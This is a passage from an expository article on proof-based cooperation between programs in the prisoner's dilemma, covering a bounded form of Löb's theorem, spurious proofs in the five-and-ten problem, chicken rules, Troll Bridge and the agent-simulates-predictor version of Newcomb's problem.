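He also pointed out that the ordinary theorem does not apply to a bounded agent. The theorem's premise is that if *p* has a proof of any length, *p* is true. A FairBot that searches only proofs of up to 10¹⁰⁰ characters satisfies a weaker condition, because a longer proof of cooperation would not make it cooperate.

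In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch announced a proof that limited agents do behave this way. Several people had told him they expected this, but he "had never seen a satisfactory proof". Earlier work by the logician Pavel Pudlák came close but did not cover these agents, because the statement they try to prove often mentions the length limit itself. *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2019) is the journal version.

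### The bounded theorem

Let *p*[*k*] be a statement about the number *k*, such as "two copies of DUPOC(*k*) cooperate". Let *f*(*k*) be an increasing function that a program can compute. The theorem's premise is that the proof system can prove the following:

> For every *k* > *k*₁: if *p*[*k*] has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) characters, then *p*[*k*] is true.

The conclusion is that there is a threshold *k*₂ such that the system proves:

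> For every *k* > *k*₂: *p*[*k*] is true.

For every constant *c*, *f*(*k*) must exceed *c* · lg *k* once *k* is large enough, where lg is the base-2 logarithm. This is because a proof about a particular *k* has to contain that number, perhaps many times, and each copy takes roughly lg *k* binary digits.

This form of the condition assumes that if a statement has a proof of *n* characters, the system can prove in at most *e* · *n* characters that such a proof exists, for some constant *e*. Critch's general theorem allows this second proof to be longer, but then *f* has to grow faster.

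The proof uses a second length limit, *g*(*k*), which must grow faster than lg *k* but stay well below *f*(*k*). If *f*(*k*) = *k*, then *g*(*k*) can be the square root of *k*. In the steps below, a "short" proof has at most *g*(*k*) characters.

1. **Build a self-referring sentence.** A standard technique in logic produces a sentence ψ[*k*] that is equivalent to "if ψ[*k*] has a short proof, then *p*[*k*]". One proof of fixed length establishes this equivalence for every *k*. Applying it to a particular *k* costs a constant multiple of lg *k* characters.
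2. **Suppose that ψ[*k*] has a short proof.** The system can then prove that this short proof exists, which costs at most *e* · *g*(*k*) characters.
3. **Join the pieces.** The proof of ψ[*k*] establishes "if ψ[*k*] has a short proof, then *p*[*k*]", and the previous step establishes that it has one. Together they prove *p*[*k*] in about *g*(*k*) + *e* · *g*(*k*) + *c* · lg *k* characters.
4. **Compare this with the budget.** When *k* is large enough, the total is less than *f*(*k*). By the theorem's premise, *p*[*k*] is then true.
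5. **Notice what has been proved.** Steps 2 to 4 show that if ψ[*k*] has a short proof, then *p*[*k*] is true. But that is exactly what ψ[*k*] means. The system has therefore proved ψ[*k*] for all large *k*, in a single proof of some fixed length *N*.
6. **Apply that proof to one value of *k*.** This gives a proof of ψ[*k*] with about *N* + *c* · lg *k* characters. Since *g* outgrows the logarithm, this is a short proof once *k* is large enough. So ψ[*k*] does have a short proof, and *p*[*k*] follows.

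The threshold *k*₂ comes from steps 4 and 6, which hold only if *k* is large enough for one length to fit inside another. The threshold must also be at least *k*₁, where the premise starts to hold.

Suppose, for illustration, that *e* is 10, *c* is 1,000, *N* is 10,000 and *f*(*k*) = *k*. If *g*(*k*) is the square root of *k*, step 4 works once *k* reaches about 15,000 characters, but step 6 needs about 1.65 billion. If *g*(*k*) is *k*/20 instead, both steps work once *k* reaches about 583,000. The programs are the same in both calculations, so a threshold calculated this way is only an upper limit. The programs might start to cooperate at a much smaller budget.

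To get the DUPOC result, let *p*[*k*] be "DUPOC(*k*) cooperates with DUPOC(*k*)" and let *f*(*k*) = *k*. If *p*[*k*] has a proof of at most *k* characters, DUPOC(*k*) finds it and cooperates, which makes *p*[*k*] true. This is provable from the code, so the premise holds for every *k*, and above the threshold both copies cooperate. Replacing "cooperates" with "defects" gives the result for CUPOD, and neither argument uses the payoffs.

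The theorem determines the outcome only above the threshold. When the budget is too small to write down *p*[*k*], the programs take their default actions. Between these two ranges, the proof does not rule out their choices switching several times as *k* grows.

### Opponents with other budgets and other code

Two programs from different designers will rarely have the same budget. If one copy of DUPOC has too small a budget to find a proof, it defects. The other copy then defects too, however large its budget, because it can't prove the false statement that its opponent cooperates. Raising one player's budget therefore can't produce cooperation until the other's is large enough.

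A very large budget can also make an agent's code too long for its opponent's proofs to mention. The number *n* appears in the code of DUPOC(*n*), so if *n* has a million digits, a program limited to proofs of 100,000 characters can't write out that code in a proof. Critch solves this by raising the limit for longer opponents. The revised FairBot with budget *k* searches for proofs of up to *k* + *G*(ℓ) characters, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's code and *G* grows fast enough to leave room for writing and checking proofs that mention the opponent.

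An agent is *G*-fair if the system can prove that the agent cooperates whenever a proof within that limit shows that its opponent cooperates with it. Critch's robust cooperation theorem states that for any two *G*-fair agents *A* and *B*, there is a threshold *r* such that they cooperate with each other whenever both of their budgets are greater than *r*. The agents can have different budgets and almost entirely different code.

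Barasz and colleagues give an argument about unlimited agents that shows why the programs needn't match. Let *A* stand for "the first agent cooperates" and *B* for "the second agent cooperates". If *A* is provable then *B* is true, and if *B* is provable then *A* is true. A proof of "*A* and *B*" would contain a proof of each, so it would make both true. "*A* and *B*" therefore follows by Löb's theorem.

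*G*-fairness requires an agent to reward cooperation that it can verify, but not to punish defection. A program that always cooperates is therefore *G*-fair, even though any opponent can exploit it. DUPOC is *G*-fair too, but it never cooperates with an opponent who defects, because it cooperates only after proving that the opponent will cooperate, and its proof system is sound.

Barasz and colleagues observe that two FairBots can cooperate even if they use different proof systems, as long as both systems can prove everything in some common core that is strong enough for the argument. *Comparing Payor & Löb* objects that cooperation based on Löb's theorem is too sensitive to the strength of the players' systems. An agent might trust two systems almost equally, yet the choice between them could decide whether it cooperates. The common-core result largely answers this objection for FairBot,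 but the objection does apply to some more elaborate agents.

Critch and colleagues also describe a randomised version of DUPOC, which searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with probability at least *q*. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability *q*. If *q* is at least one half and the budget is large enough, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1. With *q* at 90 per cent, that is at least 80 per cent, or 81 per cent if their random choices are independent.

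### Programs that prove a conditional

DUPOC looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate. CIMCIC, short for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation", looks for a proof of the weaker statement "if I cooperate, my opponent will cooperate", and defects if it finds none. Critch and colleagues prove that when *k* is large, two copies of CIMCIC cooperate with each other, and so do CIMCIC and DUPOC. The result for two copies may seem surprising, because each copy's cooperation depends on the other's.

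The theorem allows *f*(*k*) to be smaller than *k* because turning a proof that both programs cooperate into a proof of the conditional that CIMCIC searches for takes a few more lines, totaling *c* characters. Critch and colleagues let *f*(*k*) be half of *k* and start at *k*₁ = 2*c*, so that the extra lines always fit in the other half.

A related program, DIMCID, defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". It seems designed to defect only against opponents who would take advantage of it, but Duclaux and colleagues prove that with a large enough budget it defects against every program. This includes a program that always cooperates, although in 2022 Critch and colleagues had given it as an easy exercise to show that DIMCID cooperates with that program. If DIMCID finds a proof of the conditional, it defects. "I cooperate" is then false, which makes the conditional true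 whatever the opponent does. Because the conditional is self-fulfilling in this way, the bounded theorem guarantees that DIMCID can find a proof of it when the budget is large enough. This is a spurious proof in the sense defined in the next section.

Critch had given the right answer in his blog post announcing the bounded theorem, where he called the program IndignationBot. So even a specialist who had solved this problem could later be misled by how the code reads. When DIMCID's search becomes long enough, its payoff against a program that always cooperates rises from 2 to 3. At large budgets, DIMCID and DUPOC defect against each other.

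### When a program must prove that a search fails

The bounded theorem gives a short proof that a search will succeed. Proving that a search will fail can be much harder, even when it is easy to see from outside the proof system that it must fail.

Duclaux and colleagues illustrate this with a program that searches for a proof, at most *k* characters long, that it will defect. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If such a proof existed, the program would find it and cooperate, so the system would have proved something false. A sound system can't do that, so the search fails. The program therefore defects, but the system can't prove this within *k* characters.

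Search length matters when one player's cooperation depends on a failed search. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with everyone except CUPOD. It searches for a proof that its opponent's code is exactly CUPOD's, and cooperates if it finds none. It therefore always cooperates with DUPOC, but DUPOC cooperates back only if it can prove, within *k* characters, that the other program's *k*-character search fails. If a proof fits within that limit, both cooperate and each get 2. Otherwise DUPOC defects and gets 3, while the other program gets 0.

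Nobody knows whether it fits. Duclaux and colleagues show that a proof of this kind would settle an open question in logic about how many characters a system needs to prove that none of its own proofs of up to *n* characters ends in a contradiction. Harvey Friedman and Pudlák showed that it needs at least *n* raised to some small fixed power, but we don't know whether about *n* characters are enough.

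#### DUPOC against CUPOD

DUPOC defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and CUPOD cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. When they play each other, each program can find the proof it is looking for only by proving that the other's search fails. In 2022 Critch and colleagues conjectured that both searches fail at large budgets, so that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, but they couldn't prove it.

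DUPOC and CUPOD aren't perfect mirror images, because both use the same proof checker, in which the letters C and D are not swapped. Symmetry therefore can't settle what they do against each other. If they were perfect mirror images, they should do opposite things, and DUPOC would have to be the one that defects, since it never cooperates with a defector.

Duclaux and colleagues avoid this problem with a proof system in which the actions are interchangeable. They add two symbols to Peano Arithmetic, one for each action, and an axiom that one of them equals 0 and the other equals 1, without specifying which. Swapping the two symbols throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. A search for a statement therefore succeeds exactly when the search for the statement with the symbols swapped does, so the argument from symmetry works.

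In this proof system, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates at every budget, so DUPOC gets 3 and CUPOD gets 0. A larger budget protects CUPOD from a program that always defects, but not from DUPOC. The argument settles the conjecture for this proof system. It would not be enough in a system where the two actions took different numbers of characters to write, because swapping them would change the lengths of proofs.

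#### PrudentBot

FairBot gives up a point by cooperating with programs that always cooperate. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. It cooperates if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. A program that always cooperates fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 3. With unlimited searches, PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, and no opponent can exploit it.

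FairBot passes the second test only if it provably can't find a proof that a defector cooperates. Peano Arithmetic can't establish this, because it can't prove that its own proofs never lead to a contradiction. PrudentBot therefore runs this test in a stronger system, which adds the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. Barasz and colleagues note that PrudentBot would no longer cooperate with itself if it used the same system for both tests, so the objection about proof strength is right in this case.

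Critch and colleagues asked in 2022 whether a bounded PrudentBot exists. Duclaux and colleagues have since built one that runs both tests within *k* characters and defects against a program that always cooperates. It also cooperates with DUPOC and with itself if a proof that a search fails can fit within the limit, but whether one can fit is the same open question in logic. If none can, all of these games end in mutual defection, and the program loses much of its intended advantage.

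Across 12 programs, Duclaux and colleagues settle 69 of the 78 possible pairings, counting each program against itself. The other nine depend on whether a proof of failure fits within the search budget. These gaps make only a modest difference to DUPOC's prospects in a mixed population. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs in which those with higher payoffs became more common. Every population ended in full cooperation when they assumed that the doubtful proofs don't fit, and 95.9 per cent did when they assumed that the proofs do. If the proofs don't fit, both players choose DUPOC with probability at least one in nine in every fully cooperative equilibrium.

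### How large the budget must be

The bounded theorem shows that a threshold exists but doesn't give its value. Levine lists finding that value as an open problem and suggests starting with a table of the smallest *k* at which two specific agents cooperate in a weak proof system.

Part of the difficulty is bounding the work needed to check a proof. Critch and colleagues assumed that this work grows in proportion to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound for their own system, where the work grows at most as a polynomial of degree 16. This step took up 96,000 of the roughly 159,000 lines in their computer-checked proof. The weaker bound is enough for the theorem because the argument only requires checking proofs that are very short compared with *k*.

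The argument allows the threshold to be enormous. If checking a proof of *n* characters took exactly *n*¹⁶ characters, and the proof only had to contain *k* written out, the argument would need *k* to exceed (lg *k*)¹⁶. Apart from trivially small numbers, this first happens at about 3 × 10³². This is a limit on what the argument guarantees, and a cleverer proof of cooperation could be far shorter.

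Blind search is infeasible even well below such numbers, because an alphabet of 100 characters gives 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 characters. The theorem holds for any search order, so a designer can avoid blind search by putting the right proof first, but which proof is right depends on how both programs are written. A fixed list of proofs works quickly for opponents that follow a common standard, while a more general search handles more kinds of opponent but takes longer.

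Critch and colleagues conjectured that two copies of DUPOC with a well-guided search could run on an ordinary computer and finish by cooperating. The computer-checked work by Duclaux and colleagues does not settle this. They call running the search "computationally impractical" and instead establish each outcome by proving what the programs would do.

Another approach is to simplify the proof. *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* describes a pair of agents that can cooperate without Löb's theorem. The first cooperates exactly when it can prove "if I cooperate, the other agent cooperates". The second cooperates if it can prove that the first does. Because the first agent cooperates only when it has a proof, the second can always verify its cooperation. However, the second agent needs to know this about the first, and the argument would fail if the first might also cooperate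 for reasons no one can check.

### Running the opponent instead

A program could simulate its opponent instead of searching for proofs. If both players do this, each simulation contains another simulation, and neither program ever finishes. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that avoids this. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without simulating its opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

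Suppose ε is 5 per cent. When two copies meet, the chain of simulations has a 5 per cent chance of stopping at each level, so it has 20 levels on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and all the others copy it, so both players always cooperate. Against a program that always defects, this program cooperates 5 per cent of the time and averages 0.95, where DUPOC would get 1. The defector averages 1.1, much less than the 2 it could get by cooperating.

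This design also has a kind of reasoning budget, since a smaller ε means longer chains of simulation, but its behaviour doesn't flip at a threshold. Two copies cooperate at any positive ε, and the loss to a defector shrinks smoothly as ε falls. With a hard limit on running time, the agent would again need a rule for what to do when it reaches the limit.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025), by Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, extends simulation to games with more than two players and to many more outcomes, but the programs need a shared source of random numbers to reach every outcome that program equilibria allow. Critch and colleagues dispute that simulation always takes less computation than proof search. A search that begins with the right self-fulfilling statement can end the regress in one step, while simulation has to work through each level.

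Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that a simulating program and a proof-searching one can cooperate, so a designer may not have to guess which method other people will use. In practice, entrants to program tournaments have often used neither. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast AXRP, recalls in the episode *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026) that many entrants to one tournament checked whether the opponent's code contained a particular string declaring that it would cooperate. He doubts that this quite makes sense, since any program can include the string and defect anyway, but thinks it may be better than nothing for a program that can't do much computation.

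## Valid proofs that lead an agent to the worse action

DIMCID defects against a harmless opponent because its own defection makes the premise of a conditional false. An agent with no opponent can mislead itself in the same way. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that cares only about money chooses between a $5 note and a $10 note. The agent in *Embedded Agency* searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get *x*, and if I take the $10 I get *y*". It takes the $5 if it proves such a statement with *x* larger than *y*, and takes the $10 if the search runs out first.

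With a long enough search, this agent takes the $5, even though the $5 is never worth more. To see why, let *P* be the statement "if I take the $5 I get 5, and if I take the $10 I get 0":

1. Suppose *P* has a proof that the agent can find. The agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The agent gets 5, so the first half of *P* is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the $10, so the second half of *P* has a false premise, which makes it true as well.
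4. So if *P* is provable, *P* is true. The system can prove this from the agent's code, and by Löb's theorem it therefore proves *P*.

A limited search needs the bounded version of the theorem, which is why the budget has to be large.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The proof is valid, but its conclusion about the $10 is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10, and the agent doesn't take it because it found the proof. Thinking for longer doesn't correct the mistake, because the agent acts only on proofs that favour the $5, even though it can also prove in a few lines that taking the $10 yields 10.

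Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, points out that an agent can avoid the problem by aiming for a fixed target. Suppose it takes an action only after proving that the action yields at least 7. Taking the action makes the premise true, so the payoff really is at least 7 and a proof can't lead the agent to the $5. The designer has to choose the target well, since a target of 4 would let the agent settle for the $5. The problem also arises for any agent that keeps to a fallback action unless it proves, within a time limit, that another action is better. It can therefore matter in practice even though, as Fallenstein notes, realistic agents can rarely prove that an action is the best one.

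### Slepnev's example

Fallenstein was the first to notice that spurious proofs threaten agents like the one Slepnev described in 2010. Slepnev worked out a full case two years later in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, where UDT stands for updateless decision theory. The example has three programs:

- The world program runs the agent and pays 5 if the agent returns 1. Otherwise it pays 10.
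- The agent receives a proof and checks it. If it is a valid proof that some action yields *u* and that not taking this action yields at most *u*, the agent takes the action. If the proof fails the check, the agent works out what to do by other means.
- The proof finder goes through all possible proofs until it reaches one of a particular statement *X*, and hands that proof to the agent.

*X* is the statement "if the agent returns 1, the payoff is 5, and if it doesn't return 1, the payoff is at most 5". The second half looks false, because the world program gives a payoff of 10 for anything other than 1. *X* also has to describe what the agent does when it receives the proof of *X*, and a proof can't contain a full copy of itself. Slepnev avoids this problem by having *X* refer to the proof finder's code, which is short, instead of the proof it produces.

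Suppose *X* has a proof. The finder finds it and passes it to the agent, which checks it and returns 1, and the world program gives the agent 5. The first half of *X* is then true, and the second half is also true because the agent returned 1. The system can prove each of these steps from the three programs, so it proves "if *X* is provable, then *X*". By Löb's theorem, *X* is provable. The finder therefore finds a proof, and the agent gets 5 when it could have had 10.

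In the comments under Slepnev's post, Vladimir Nesov, who worked with him on these models, attributed the failure to two features. The finder ignores honest proofs and accepts only a proof of *X*, which Nesov compared to "motivated skepticism". The agent then acts on any valid proof it receives, so an adviser could get it to take any action by supplying only valid proofs.

### How search order decides the action

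A designer could get the same failure by accident. Slepnev changes the world program so that it runs a long calculation before returning 10. A proof that the better action returns 10 is now longer because it has to work through the calculation. The spurious proof stays about the same length, because it relies only on the agent not taking that action. A search that begins with the actions likely to have short proofs may find the spurious proof first.

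Suppose the agent searches the shortest proofs first and stops once it has a payoff for each note. Suppose also that a spurious proof about the $10 would need 5,000 characters. If the honest proof needs 1,000, the agent finds it and takes the $10. No spurious proof then exists at any length, because a sound system can't prove that an agent who gets $10 gets $0. If the calculation stretches the honest proof to 50,000 characters, the agent can reach the spurious proof first and take the $5. Raising its budget to a million characters wouldn't help, because the agent would stop before reaching the honest proof.

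Slepnev also points out that if the slow branch yields 0, returning 1 is the right choice, but the agent might still return 1 because of a spurious proof. Someone who saw only its choices would not notice the problem.

One reader asked whether a world program could be designed so that an agent searching proofs from shortest to longest always finds a particular spurious proof first. Slepnev didn't know. Another reader tried several constructions and found errors in some of them.

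Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with known search order*, works out exactly how search order affects an agent that can immediately tell whether any statement has a proof. For each action, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. If the proof system proves that the agent won't take an action, every payoff for that action is provable, so the agent records whichever it tests first. Otherwise it records the true payoff.

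Applied to the two notes, with possible payoffs of 0, 5 and 10 and ties going to the $10, Benson-Tilsen's theorem gives:

| First payoff tested for the $10 | First payoff tested for the $5 | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 10 | Any | $10 |
| 0 | 5 or 10 | $5 |
| 0 | 0 | $10 |

In the middle row, suppose the system proved that the agent won't take the $10. The agent would test 0 first, record 0 for the $10 and take the $5. So if the system proves that the agent won't take the $10, the agent won't take it. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove that the agent won't take it, without the initial assumption. The argument fails if the agent tests 10 first, because under the same assumption it would record 10 and take the $10. The result in the last row depends on the rule for ties. If the system were inconsistent, the agent would record 0 for both notes and take the $10. The system can't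 rule this out because it can't prove its own consistency, so the argument fails there too.

Benson-Tilsen proves that testing the highest possible payoff first for every action is the only order that guarantees the best choice whatever the true payoffs are. Slepnev's 2010 agent was similarly protected because it acted on the largest payoff it could prove. The time-limited agent in *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* (2012) was too. It proves minimum payoffs and takes one box in Newcomb's problem if its limit is long enough. Benson-Tilsen's guarantee assumes that the payoff depends only on the action and that the system can prove what each action yields. An agent dealing with other agents may not be able to prove either.

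### Playing chicken

Under Nesov's remedy, if the proof system proves that the agent won't take some action, the agent immediately takes it. Researchers call this "playing chicken with the universe". The agent never has to do this, because a sound system can't prove a statement that the agent would then make false.

Slepnev used the rule in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). A halting oracle is an imaginary device that determines whether any program will ever stop, and the agent uses it to learn whether a statement has a proof of any length. After checking that no proof rules out any of its actions, the agent finds a provable payoff for each action and takes the action with the highest payoff.

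Slepnev proves that this agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, and the same argument works for the two notes. The system can prove from the world program alone that taking the $10 yields 10. If it also proved that taking the $10 yields 0, the two results would imply that the agent doesn't take the $10. The chicken rule would then make the agent take the $10, so the system would have proved a falsehood. A sound system therefore proves only the correct payoffs.

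This model also resolved Slepnev's complaint that earlier agents' limit on proof length was "a magic constant", a number in the agent's code that could not be derived from the world program. Removing the limit alone would not have been enough, because the agent might stop at a spurious proof before it reached a non-spurious one. With the oracle and the chicken rule, the agent needs no proof budget and takes whichever action its system proves to be best.

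But no computer can include a halting oracle. The agent also has no answer when some action lacks a provable payoff, which Slepnev says often happens in games between players in different positions. Benson-Tilsen writes that the rule seems to work by sabotaging the agent's knowledge of itself, and that it's unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its own code would keep the rule. Benson-Tilsen adds that the rule doesn't carry over easily to agents that use probabilities, because taking any action that has probability zero might only raise that probability to something infinitesimally small.

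*Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov, 2012) gives a version that needs no oracle. Suppose the honest proofs have at most *L* characters. Joining a spurious proof of similar length to an honest one would prove, in a little over 2*L* characters, that the agent won't take the action. If the agent searches for such proofs up to that length and takes the action whenever it finds one, soundness rules out the spurious proof. But the designer has to know *L* beforehand. A reader objected that the length of this search is part of the agent's code, so increasing it could also increase *L*. Nesov agreed that this was possible and said that the method needs an upper limit on *L* that holds regardless of the search length.

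Slepnev's *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012) lets the agent find *L* for itself:

1. The agent searches until it has proved at least one payoff for each action. *L* is the length of the longest of these proofs.
2. It then checks every proof shorter than 10ᴸ characters. If one shows that it won't take some action, it takes that action.
3. Otherwise, it takes the action with the best payoff from the first step.

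Suppose the first step finds a spurious proof that taking the $10 yields 0. That proof has to include the statement being proved, which contains the programs' code, so it can't be very short. The second step's search is much longer, so it can also reach the genuine proof and the conclusion that the agent doesn't take the $10. The agent would then take the $10, contradicting what the system proved, so a sound system can't have produced the spurious proof.

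The agent no longer needs a fixed limit, but the designer must still choose how much further the second search goes. Slepnev told a reader that *L* + 1 should be enough in practice, and that the huge margin mainly made the agent's behaviour easier to prove. The design fails if the spurious proof is exponentially shorter than the honest one. Slepnev hadn't found such a case but thought someone could probably build one. The second search is also far too long for any computer to finish.

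### Uncertainty and exploration

Even if no real agent is certain what it will do, this uncertainty often fails to help, according to *Embedded Agency*. An agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the usual mistake when reasoning about that case. Uncertainty can also give an agent bad reasons for its choice. Suppose an agent always turns left, and expects to turn right only if a cosmic ray damages its circuits. It may think turning right would be a disaster, because it would have to be malfunctioning to do so.

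Another approach is to have the agent explore by occasionally taking each action at random and learning what happens. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* treats exploration as the counterpart of the chicken rule for agents that learn probabilities, since both keep the agent from being certain that it won't take an action. With enough repetition, an exploring agent can learn that the $10 is worth more.

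But exploration shows an agent what an action does when nobody could have predicted it. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's code. A random theft might be profitable because the interviewer couldn't have foreseen it, but an applicant with a policy of stealing wouldn't be hired.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that agents embedded in their environments need a theory of "counterpossibles", statements about what would follow if something logically impossible were true. The repairs described so far work without such a theory by keeping the agent from proving which action it will take.

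### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat found a problem that defeats several of these repairs, and Demski described it in *Troll Bridge* (2019). An agent can cross a bridge, for a payoff of 10 if the bridge holds, or take a worse route, for a payoff of 0. A troll blows up the bridge, for a payoff of −10, if the agent crosses for a bad reason. In the simplest version, the troll does this if the agent crosses and Peano Arithmetic, the agent's proof system, is inconsistent. The agent takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove, and its design avoids the usual spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem.

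Peano Arithmetic is consistent, so the bridge would hold. The agent still refuses to cross:

1. Suppose the agent crosses.
2. Suppose also that Peano Arithmetic proves that crossing yields −10.
3. According to its code, the agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing yields 10 or 0.
4. Peano Arithmetic has then proved two different payoffs for an action that the agent takes, so it is inconsistent.
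5. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does yield −10.
6. So if Peano Arithmetic proves that crossing yields −10, crossing yields −10. The agent's system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it proves that crossing yields −10.

Demski worries that the agent becomes certain of the explosion when it should be unsure. He doesn't object to its refusal to cross, since an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove its system consistent and so can't prove that the bridge is safe.

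The mistake is plainer in an agent that weighs probabilities. This agent follows a chicken rule, which makes it cross if it assigns crossing a probability of zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses for that reason. A similar argument makes the agent certain that crossing would cause an explosion. It would refuse to cross even if an explosion lost it only 0.000001 units of utility and a safe crossing gained it 10, although a small chance of such a small loss should hardly matter.

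One reader thought the agent's reasoning was sane, since an agent that must prove its own system consistent before crossing, which only an inconsistent system could do, should not cross. Demski replied with an analogy to chess, where a player has to work out what a move leads to before deciding that only a mad player would make it. Otherwise the player might reject a good move as mad when it looks that way only because the player avoids it.

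### Crossing at first, then refusing

In a repeated version, the agent uses a logical inductor and sometimes explores at random. The troll blows up the bridge only on those exploratory crossings. According to Demski, the agent may cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, and then find the Löbian argument and stop. It switches to the worse action only because of further reasoning, since its experience on ordinary rounds gave it no reason to change.

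Demski had sketched a proof of this reversal in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, for an agent that uses an early stage of its reasoning to choose a policy for using later conclusions. On round *n*, it chooses the policy after *f*(*n*) steps. Making *f* grow slowly delays the reversal but doesn't prevent it, because the argument takes a finite number of steps and any *f* that grows without limit will eventually reach that number. If the argument took 1,000 steps, an agent with *f*(*n*) = *n* would reach it on round 1,000. If *f*(*n*) were log₂ *n*, the agent would reach it on round 2¹⁰⁰⁰, too late to matter in practice. But the agent would also use much less reasoning to choose its policies on every other problem, and might choose badly.

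Demski had not checked this sketch in detail, and *Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) disputes that the reversal is inevitable. In a standard logical inductor, traders can bet as much as they like on a statement once it has a proof, because they can no longer lose. A proof that crossing is bad would therefore push up the price of that statement and stop the agent from crossing, and the Löbian argument depends on this step. The post describes a modified inductor that limits these bets, so a well-funded trader who favours crossing can outweigh them. A proof would then no longer guarantee that the agent refuses to cross, and the Löbian argument fails.

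The inventor of this modification called it "horribly hacky", and one step relies on an unproved conjecture about gamblers. The same post concludes that standard inductors probably end up refusing to cross. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski objects that this kind of solution works by making the agent respect logic less strictly. Restoring that strictness would improve the agent's beliefs but make its decision worse, and Troll Bridge itself is the only reason not to restore it.

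Demski would rather separate two estimates that most of these agents treat as one. One is the payoff the agent expects if it learns that it has crossed, and the other is the payoff it expects crossing to cause. He argues that the two should agree in real situations, since otherwise someone could offer the agent a set of bets on which it is sure to lose. But they may differ inside a hypothetical argument. If the agent supposes that it has a proof that crossing is bad, it can still expect crossing to cause a payoff of 10. It would then cross for a good reason and the bridge would hold, so supposing the proof exists wouldn't imply that crossing is bad. Löb's theorem therefore wouldn't apply, and the agent would never find such a proof.

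Demski had not built such an agent, and he listed the rules for these estimates as an open question. He had earlier conceded that Troll Bridge might be too hard, in which case agents that reason logically would remain vulnerable to this kind of argument. Dropping the chicken rule to avoid the problem would bring back the spurious proofs that the rule was meant to stop, which Demski considers much more common.

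## Why greater computing power can earn an agent less

The Troll Bridge agent loses money because of a conclusion about its own proof system. An agent can also lose money by correctly working out what someone else has concluded about it. The computer scientist Gary Drescher described the standard example, a version of Newcomb's problem called "agent simulates predictor". The predictor has much less computing power than the agent and can't run the agent's program, so it relies on a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions and how much computing power the agent has. The agent can run the predictor's entire program.

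The agent runs the simulation and learns with certainty what is in the opaque box. Taking both boxes adds $1,000 whatever that box contains, so the agent takes both.

The predictor can follow this argument too, without running anything, because the argument ends the same way whichever prediction the agent discovers. It expects the agent to take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty. The agent's simulation correctly shows an empty box, and the agent gets $1,000. A much simpler program that always takes only the opaque box would have gotten $1,000,000.

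Drescher's agent follows updateless decision theory. Such an agent normally takes one box because it treats the prediction as depending on its own program's output. This reasoning fails once the agent has calculated the prediction, because the prediction then has probability 1 whichever action the agent supposes it will take.

### A formal model with two cases

Slepnev modeled the problem mathematically in 2011. A later model compares two cases, in which the agent and the predictor swap resources. It uses two proof systems, Peano Arithmetic and the stronger ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC can prove that Peano Arithmetic is sound, which Peano Arithmetic can't prove about itself.

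In both cases, the predictor searches for a proof that the agent will take one box or a proof that it will take both. It fills the opaque box only if it proves that the agent will take one.

The agent searches through its proofs up to four times. It first looks for a proof that one of its actions yields $1,001,000, the total when both boxes contain money, then for $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0. It takes the first action for which it finds such a proof, and if it finds none, it takes both boxes. Benson-Tilsen found that starting with the highest payoff is safe from spurious proofs in simpler problems.

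| Case | Agent's search | Predictor's search | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trusts predictor | ZFC, proofs up to length *N* | Peano Arithmetic, no limit | One box, $1,000,000 |
| Agent simulates predictor | Peano Arithmetic, no limit | ZFC, proofs up to length *N* | Both boxes, $1,000 |

No computer could run the unlimited search in the second case, but the model also has a version in which both searches are limited, with one limit far larger than the other.

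#### The lemma

Both results depend on a lemma about any program that returns either 1 or 2 and that ZFC can quickly prove will stop within a known number of steps. According to the lemma, ZFC has a short proof that the program returns 1 if and only if Peano Arithmetic proves that it returns 1. The same holds for 2. The proof has two halves:

1. If Peano Arithmetic proves that the program returns 1, then it does return 1. ZFC can prove this because it can prove that Peano Arithmetic is sound.
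2. If the program returns 1, Peano Arithmetic proves that it does. The program stops after a limited number of steps, and Peano Arithmetic can write them all out.

The written-out run may be extremely long, but ZFC only has to prove that it exists. This proof's length grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, because the proof has to include that number. One reader pointed out that the written-out run needs more characters than the model allowed for, since each line may have to describe the program's entire memory. This doesn't affect the results, because in both cases only the player with no search limit has to find the written-out run.

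#### When the agent has the stronger axioms

Here the agent's search is limited, so the lemma applies to the agent.

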